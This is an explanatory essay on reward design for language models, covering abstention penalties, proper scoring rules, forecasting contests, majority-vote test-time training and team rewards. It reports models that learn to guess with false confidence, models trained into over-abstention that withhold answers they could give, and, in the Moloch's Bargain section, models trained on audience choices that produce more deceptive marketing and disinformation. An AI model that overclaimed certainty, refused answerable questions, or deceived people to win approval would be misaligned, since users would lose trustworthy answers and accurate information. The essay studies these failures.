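Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question that the model can't answer. One response says "I don't know" and the other seven are guesses, one of which happens to be right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and "I don't know" gets −0.38, the same as each of the six wrong guesses.

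If none of the guesses is right, all eight rewards are zero and the group has no effect. An abstention's advantage is therefore always negative or zero. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, at least one is right in 52% of groups with seven guesses and one abstention, and each of those groups trains the model away from saying "I don't know".

### Charging for errors

The simplest repair is to deduct L points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, while abstaining still earns 0, so answering pays only when

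p > L/(1 + L).

A designer who wants answers only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold t should therefore set the penalty L to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 on average, and one that is 70% likely earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

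Giving credit for abstention works equally well. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) states the threshold for any three rewards:

threshold = (abstention − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong).

Rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0 for right answers, abstentions and errors give the same threshold as 1, 0 and −3. The two schemes are also identical in training under GRPO, because one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other and GRPO normalizes rewards. Under either scheme, the abstention in the group of eight gets an advantage of +1.38, the lucky guess +2.03 and each wrong guess −0.57. The lucky guess is still reinforced, but the seven guesses now average −0.20.

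Examiners have long used negative marking for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Candidates know the rule and can decide when a guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty and a matching *explicit confidence target* in each question's instructions, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". A single model can then score best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. If the instructions omit the penalty, models that guess more do better under light penalties, and models that abstain more do better under heavy ones.

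The *Nature* paper tested whether right-or-wrong marking would reward a developer for reducing errors. Four frontier models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. Abstaining this way lowered every model's accuracy score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. Under a scoring rule equivalent to stating a penalty of 1 per wrong answer in the prompt, it raised every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30.

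### Rewarding an honest probability

A model can give an answer along with a probability q that the answer is right, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. A *scoring rule* assigns a score based on q and whether the answer is right. The rule is *proper* if reporting the probability the model actually believes gives the best expected score.

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, a penalty of (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true belief is p, then

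expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty.

A penalty equal to the absolute error, |q − a|, is improper. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q, which is linear in q, so the best report is 1 for any belief above 0.5 and 0 for any belief below it. For a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. Training with this rule would teach a model to claim certainty that it doesn't have. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. These results hold for a forecaster scored alone. A prize for the best of several forecasters can reward exaggeration even under the Brier score.

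The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a probability of 0 and incur no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for being right:

reward = a − (q − a)².

By the formula above, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². It is again highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and gains nothing by choosing a less likely one to make its forecast easier.

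Some proper rules fail this test. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If this rule replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the best available answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

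### What models learned from these rewards

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.03 for the RLCR model and 0.37 for the other.

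On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 after RLCR. The comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the other model never had to state a confidence during training. But that lack of practice can't explain why right-or-wrong training made the model's calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than it was before training.

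In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models to abstain by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for an error. They call this method reinforced hesitation. They first tried it on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

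Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH. The last two columns of the table show what each model would score per 100 problems if each error lost it 1 point or 10.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
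| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The light penalty nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by only one point. The heavy penalty cut errors by another 3.5 points but also cut right answers by about 25 points, so it is worth using only where one error does more harm than about seven right answers do good.

Results on factual questions are weaker. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared a right-or-wrong reward with one that penalized errors, using three models and two sets of questions. When the scoring also penalized errors, models trained with the second reward did better in all six comparisons, but only one scored higher than it would have by abstaining every time. In a follow-up with Qwen3-14B, changes to the training recipe produced no consistent gain. A separate model trained to decide which of Qwen's answers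 to release did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, a set of questions it had not trained on, it too scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Terven and colleagues point out that raising the penalty has no effect if every response in a group is an answer, because subtracting the group's mean cancels the change. A model that never abstains therefore can't learn from the penalty to start abstaining. TruthRL, which also gives separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors, used a language model as its verifier. Terven and colleagues caution that its gains came from different data and training settings.

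### Do stated penalties change what models do?

Training is expensive, so developers would prefer to state the penalty in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 frontier models from 2025, on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 points for an error. The four newer models in the *Nature* paper, tested in February 2026, abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

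A model can abstain more often without applying the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested for this in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. Without the line it had plenty of room, but the higher threshold still lowered it, by 5.5 points.

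The models may not know how likely they are to be right, but that can't fully explain why they largely ignore the threshold. Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They still averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly. However, two of the four model families also gave weight to their own opinion of the answer.

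Moon next fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when asked to keep its reply to a few words, this model answered 93% of the time.

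Software outside the model can enforce the threshold instead. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its own answer was right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and released only answers whose corrected estimates were above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" instruction. At 0.75, it scored lower than always abstaining when the correction came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, which covers more obscure facts. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained had the same trouble with unfamiliar questions.

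### Teaching a model to refuse too much

A model can avoid every penalty by never answering, and in the logic-puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up doing this. This was a failure of learning, because a better policy existed. Always abstaining earns 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged +0.56 per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20. Early in training a model is often wrong, so abstaining gets a positive advantage on most questions. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and give the model no signal to start answering again. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly stopped answering too. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300.

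Even the penalty of 1 may have made the model too cautious. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked that model again whenever it abstained, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it had been declining many puzzles it could solve. *UCPO*, a training method, aims to prevent such imbalances by normalizing answers and abstentions separately and adjusting the reward for uncertainty as the model improves.

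Prompts can cause the same problem. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, then asked for a best guess after each abstention to see what they had withheld. On PopQA, Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% of the questions. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. A fuller prompt set payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, asked the model how confident it was, and added principles about truthfulness. GPT-5 mini then withheld only 19% of its right answers, but the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 22% to 35.5%. Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Fewer than 65% of the model's answers were right, so it was now answering too often.

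### Who sets the penalty?

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm it would do, which differs between a trivia quiz and a medical diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues accept that nobody can set the ideal penalty for every use, and argue that even an arbitrary confidence threshold is fair if the instructions state it. That solution suits exams better than ordinary use because users rarely specify a threshold, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges. Human raters may also treat abstention as unhelpful, which would push training towards guessing.

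Mohamadi and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each level of risk, because no single model did best at every penalty. The puzzle model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. A single model trained on prompts with various penalties adjusted only weakly to them.

A stated probability lets each user apply their own threshold, but it still leaves some choice to the designer. Suppose the threshold t is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the model answers whenever its stated probability q exceeds t, and the rewards are 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. (These are the earlier rewards multiplied by 1 − t.) Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2, which is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, weighted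 equally. That may be why Mohamadi and colleagues' method, which trains for one particular penalty, scored higher than a version of RLCR, especially when the penalty was heavy.

### When the grader rejects right answers

All these rewards depend on a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of the 62 that exact text matching had marked wrong were, in their judgment, correct. They had not drawn the sample to be representative, so this isn't an error rate, but it shows that a strict checker can penalize a model for correct answers.

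A penalty for wrong answers makes this fault worse. If a grader accepts a share *a* of right answers, a model that is certain of its answer earns only a − (1 − a)L on average, which is negative whenever *a* is below the threshold t. For instance, the Hugging Face checker accepted 47% of correct general-science answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Even with a penalty of 1, a model that was always right would average 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 and would score higher by abstaining. Under right-or-wrong marking without a penalty, the same checker would only have slowed the model's learning.

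Calibration rewards have a related weakness, because the model learns to report the probability that the grader will accept its answer, not the probability that the answer is right. If the grader accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is 90% sure does best by reporting 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. To users, the model would seem unsure of things it knows. A calibration test with the same grader would not reveal the problem, since the reports match the rate at which that grader accepts answers. This applies to the HotpotQA result, where Damani and colleagues determined correctness by exact text matching. If the grader's errors are random and their rates are known, the backward correction described earlier recovers the true probability: (0.64 − 0.1) ÷ (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.9.

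## What happens when a score depends on what others answered?

A forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule does best by being honest, but that can change when the payment also depends on other people's answers. Subtracting other people's scores from the forecaster's own doesn't change the incentive to be honest. If only the best score wins a prize, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate, and if answers are rewarded for agreeing with the majority, a correct minority answer earns nothing.

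### Contests with one winner

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.6, they tie and each wins half the time. If one reports 0.61 instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The other can respond with 0.62, and so on until both report 1, claiming to be certain. Neither then gains by reporting less, because the lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is 40% of the time.

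The honest report still has the best expected score. For a forecaster who believes 0.6, reporting 0.61 raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001, but it raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A small exaggeration can therefore benefit even forecasters who care mostly about their scores and only slightly about winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters with both motives and found that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Well-calibrated forecasters then look overconfident, although a decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it.

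With more than two contestants, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice could raise her chance of winning from zero to one half by reporting 0 or 1.

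The distortion need not be towards extremes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly report 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them instead reports slightly less than 0.5, that person wins almost half the time.

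Real contestants do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. According to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a forum post, such distortions are larger when a contest has fewer questions. With many questions, luck averages out and accuracy counts for more.

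Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the organizer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasters exaggerate than when they are honest. But better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

### Honesty by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can make honesty strictly better than every other report. Such a rule has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result.

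Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning on a single event is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

These chances always add up to 1. In the two-person example, if the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, the expected score is 0.76 for an honest report of 0.6 and 0.6 for a report of 1. Claiming certainty against an honest rival therefore lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 42%.

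The drawback of the lottery is that the prize often goes to the wrong person. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. If there are many independent events, the organizer can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then almost surely wins in the long run, but this can take a very large number of events. Suppose an organizer with 100 forecasters wants to be 95% sure of picking one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. By the bounds that Frongillo and colleagues derive, about 1,500 events are enough if everyone is honest and the best total score wins, while the lotteries need up to 444,000. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

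Frongillo and colleagues show that a competition needs far fewer events if it tolerates slightly dishonest reports. They choose the winner with a standard online-learning algorithm, designed so that a small change in one report has only a small effect on anyone's chances of winning. Any report far from the forecaster's true belief is then worse than some alternative, whatever the others do. The number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it does when everyone is honest.

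### Pools that subtract other people's scores

The lottery's formula comes from an older payment scheme in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). Each forecaster receives their own proper score minus the average score of the others. The payments sum to zero, so a group can run the scheme without a sponsor.

An accurate forecaster can lose money in such a pool. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, one forecaster reports 0.7 and the other reports 0.9. If the event happens, their scores are 0.91 and 0.99, so the accurate forecaster pays 0.08. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.51 and 0.19, and the accurate forecaster receives 0.32. The scheme therefore penalizes the accurate forecaster 70% of the time but rewards them by 0.04 on average. A forecaster whose rivals are better informed will lose money on average, but misreporting would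 increase the expected loss.

Honesty remains optimal because a forecaster's report doesn't affect the others' scores. The scheme takes an ordinary proper score and subtracts an amount that the forecaster cannot influence.

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended the scheme to people who stake different amounts. Each person receives

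stake × (1 + own score − average score, weighted by stake).

The average now includes the person's own score, which weakens the reward for accuracy but doesn't reverse it. Lambert and colleagues prove that the pool always pays out exactly what it takes in, that nobody gains by splitting a stake between several accounts, and that participants who report their true beliefs never expect to lose.

The scheme doesn't always pay the best-informed people. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that participants can guarantee themselves a profit when others disagree. If two forecasters report 0.5 and 0.9, a third who reports 0.7 earns 0.04 under Kilgour and Gerchak's payment whether or not the event happens. Someone who knows nothing about the event could earn this just by averaging the other reports.

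Comparing forecasters' scores can give them a reason to misreport their beliefs even without ranking. Witkowski and colleagues warn against setting each forecaster's chance of winning to their share of the total score. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a probability of 0.6, and one reports 0.6. The other does best by reporting about 0.56. The total score is lower when the less likely outcome occurs, so each point then adds more to the chance of winning, which favours shifting the report towards that outcome.

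### When the majority supplies the answer key

Contests and pools compare forecasts with a real outcome. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, instead trains a language model on questions with no answer key. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of the responses, giving a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest. A correct answer that differs from the label gets 0, and under GRPO its advantage is negative.

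The method nevertheless worked well in the original experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The contamination described earlier makes that model's gains hard to interpret, but Llama-3.1-8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%. In one run on AMC problems, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training, so it had done more than learn to repeat its original majority answers.

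When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were the same as a correct answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong label still gives a wrong answer the reward of 0 it deserves, unless the two match. Few wrong answers matched because the label was the model's most common answer, and the model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

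Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question whose true answer is 21. It answers 12 twice, 21 once, and seven other wrong numbers once each. The label is 12, the most common answer. The seven other wrong answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 70% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. But the two answers of 12 get an advantage of +2, and the correct answer gets −0.5.

Reward accuracy therefore makes the grader look better than it is. On any question with a wrong label, the grader accepts no right answers and at least some wrong ones, so Youden's J is negative (−0.22 in the example). A model that gave only scattered wrong answers would have almost perfect reward accuracy but no correct answer to learn from. The useful signal must come mainly from questions where the majority is right, along with whatever carries over to other questions.

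There is some evidence of such carry-over. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a model on one problem at a time and rewarded it for confidence. They chose six problems on which the model's highest-reward answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right.

### What happens in longer runs

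*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The first is an unrepresentative sample of answers, which becomes less likely with more votes. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among eight responses picks the wrong label about 39% of the time, and a vote among 64 does so about 21% of the time. The second cause is that the model's most likely answer is wrong, in which case more votes make the wrong label more likely.

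He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1, whether or not it is right. In their analysis, each round fully optimizes the reward, with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the current model. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 55% would rise to 77%, 90% and 96% over three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

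They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked at least as well as correct labels. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the settings mostly affected when this happened, and even the most stable combination collapsed by about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one of these runs fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. In another study they cite, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

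In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw collapse with training sets of 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, while training on a large one changes it in general. This would help explain the original results, since AIME and AMC are small benchmarks.

Average accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem across three models and found that 21.6% degraded while only 0.7% were newly learned. The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A problem counted as degraded if its accuracy started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 percentage points, so the model may still have solved it sometimes. A problem counted as learned only if its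 accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%.

Most of the damage was in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH-500, 53.8% of its problems degraded, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them reliably. Llama's reported score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the problem counts. Problems that ended up degraded or always wrong made up 90% of the benchmark, and by the last third of training the correct answer almost never won the vote on them. The reported score may come from an earlier point in training.

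Lin and colleagues found that the majority answer to a contested problem often changes early in training before settling. While it is still changing, their method weakens the reward and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least eight votes. Once the majority answer has settled, the method skips many of the updates on that contested problem. This cut the share of degraded problems for Llama on MATH-500 to 24.0%. But the method cannot distinguish a correct minority answer from a wrong one, and results got worse when they gave minority answers more weight.

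Outside evidence can help correct a wrong consensus. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool to check answers before the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers this tool accepted were right, yet weighting votes by its verdicts beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

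### Paying for honest minority reports

Economists have looked for payments that make honesty worthwhile when nobody can check the answers, as with customer reviews. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or poor. At a good one, 10% of diners have a bad meal, and at a poor one 40% do. A diner who has a bad meal should think there is an 80% chance that the restaurant is poor, and expect 34% of other diners to have had a bad meal. A diner who has a good meal should expect 22%. If the site pays reviewers for agreeing with another reviewer, and the others are honest, the unhappy diner gets paid 34% of the time for saying "bad" and 66% for saying "good".

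*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed *peer prediction*, which instead pays for information about another person's report. The site converts each review into a forecast of what another reviewer will say, and pays the reviewer by a proper scoring rule. A "bad" review becomes a forecast of a 34% chance that the other reviewer will say "bad", and a "good" review becomes a forecast of a 22% chance. The unhappy diner believes the chance is 34%, so the honest review has the lower expected Brier penalty, 0.224 for "bad" compared with 0.239 for "good".

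This works only if the site's operators know all the probabilities, the diners agree on them, and each diner expects the others to be honest. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own report, but there are other equilibria. If everyone says "good" regardless of their meal, each reviewer's penalty is 0.048, and a reviewer who honestly said "bad" would instead be penalized 0.116. Reviewers do better in this uninformative equilibrium than when everyone is honest.

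Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes the need for the site to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The answer's score is

log(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even when only a minority gives it. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, because their own opinion is evidence about everyone else's. They should therefore expect the group to underestimate it.

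If the restaurant is poor, 40% say "bad" but the average prediction is that only 26% will, so "bad" scores +0.42 and "good" scores −0.20. If the restaurant is good, "bad" scores −0.83 and "good" scores +0.16. The unhappy diner, who is 80% sure the restaurant is poor, expects +0.17 from an honest answer and −0.12 from a false one. Under a majority vote, "bad" would lose in both cases.

The truth serum requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same experience, and expect others to be honest. It also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone answers by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, all scores are zero, and a person who switches to answering honestly gains nothing. Unlike in the peer-prediction example, respondents can expect to score higher if everyone is honest than if everyone tosses a coin, because both kinds of diner expect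 a positive score under honesty.

### Competing for an audience

Some contests have no correct answer, and the winner is whoever the audience prefers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete to sell products, win votes and attract engagement on social media. Other language models played the audience, and El and Zou trained the competing models on the audience's choices.

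| Task | Gain in competitive success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harmful content increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These are relative changes, so a large percentage can reflect a low starting rate. A simulated audience may also be easier to mislead than a real one. An audience that prefers an attractive falsehood would reward it even if the writer had no rivals, so the audience's preferences may matter more here than the competition. Either way, an accurate sales pitch gets a below-average reward whenever a misleading one is more persuasive.

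## What happens when one payoff is shared by a team or by many steps?

When several agents share one payoff, an agent that does its part correctly still scores badly if a teammate makes a mistake. Similarly, the correct steps of a long answer score badly if a later step is wrong. These bad scores usually only slow learning, because correct acts still score higher on average. But if a correct act scores well only when the other agents' acts or the later steps are also correct, and they usually aren't, training makes the correct act less likely.

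### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that shows the problem. Two players each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff.

| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b | Player 2 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
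| Player 1 chooses b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1 chooses c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest payoff is 11, when both players choose a. But an independent learner sees only its own action and the payoff, so it judges each action by its average payoff. If the other player chooses at random, player 1's average is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 for a, −5.7 for b and +1.7 for c, and player 2's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and +3.7. Both players therefore learn to choose c and receive 5.

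In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the players then moved from c to b, one at a time. While player 2 kept choosing c, player 1 discovered that b pays 6. Once player 1 had switched, player 2 discovered that b pays 7. They stayed with b because a player who tries a alone gets −30. If the partner divides its choices between a and b, a becomes the best reply only when the partner chooses a more than 73% of the time.

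Wei and Luke (2016) call this *relative overgeneralization* in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*. Learners prefer a worse joint action because each player's part in it earns more when the partner's action is arbitrary. The payoffs contain no error, and a single learner controlling both players could find the payoff of 11 by trying all nine combinations. For separate learners, the game penalizes action *a* on average, but that average depends on how the partner currently behaves, which changes during training.

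### Discounting early bad outcomes

The payoff of −30 comes from the partner's exploration, so one remedy is to give low payoffs less weight. *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, does this by adapting Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The adapted learner raises an estimate quickly after a good payoff and lowers it slowly after a bad one.

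Suppose upward adjustments are ten times as strong as downward ones, and the partner chooses at random. The estimate Q for action a settles where the two balance:

10 × (11 − Q) = (Q + 30) + (Q − 0), so Q ≈ 6.7.

The same calculation gives player 1 an estimate of 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, and player 2 an estimate of 3.3 for b and 5.4 for c. Both players now prefer a.

Permanent optimism misleads agents when payoffs vary for reasons other than the partner's exploration. In a noisy version of the game, two players who both choose b get 14 or 0 with equal probability, while two who both choose a get 10 or 12. The average payoffs are the same as before, 7 for b and 11 for a, but b's highest payoff is now above a's, so an optimist prefers b.

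*Lenient* learning starts out optimistic and becomes stricter. At the default settings in Wei and Luke's version, the learner at first ignores 98% of payoffs that are lower than its estimate for an action, but only 5% once it has tried that action 1,000 times. Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times, with settings tuned for each game, and counted how often the players learned the best joint action.

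| Learner | Climbing game | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 25.6% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 90.2% |

An earlier lenient method did about as well. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) reports that it succeeded in 99.2% of runs on the original game and 93.5% on the noisy one.

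### Pay for other people's work

A shared payoff can also reward an agent that does nothing. Suppose four partners divide their firm's output equally. An hour's work adds 10 to the output, and the partner who does it would need 6 to make up for the effort. The hour is worth working for the group, but that partner receives only 2.5 of the 10, so each partner does better by idling and collecting a quarter of what the others produce.

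*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that changing the shares cannot solve this if the team pays out exactly what it produces and nobody can observe individual effort. The lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) give a full proof, and the example shows the idea. Output is 40 if all four partners work and 30 if one idles. To deter idling, the idler's pay must fall by at least 6. Since nobody knows who idled, everyone's pay must fall by at least 6, or at least 24 in total, but the team has only 10 less to share.

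The problem disappears if the team does not have to pay out everything. An owner could pay each partner 8 when output reaches 40 and nothing otherwise, keeping the remaining 8. If the others all work, a partner then gains 2 by working and nothing by idling. But this scheme can also penalize good work, because one partner's failure costs the other three their pay. A partner who expects a colleague to idle also has no reason to work.

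Reinforcement learning agents usually aren't penalized for effort, and each receives the whole team reward instead of a share. They gain nothing by idling, but they can still learn to do it. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the *lazy agent* problem and illustrate it with a two-player football team rewarded for goals. If the better player scores from 30% of shots and the weaker one from 10%, the team loses 0.2 goals on average each time the weaker player shoots in the other's place. The weaker player learns not to shoot and so never improves. As *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) points out, such an agent still receives the reward for its teammates' performance, so its score doesn't show that it is idle.

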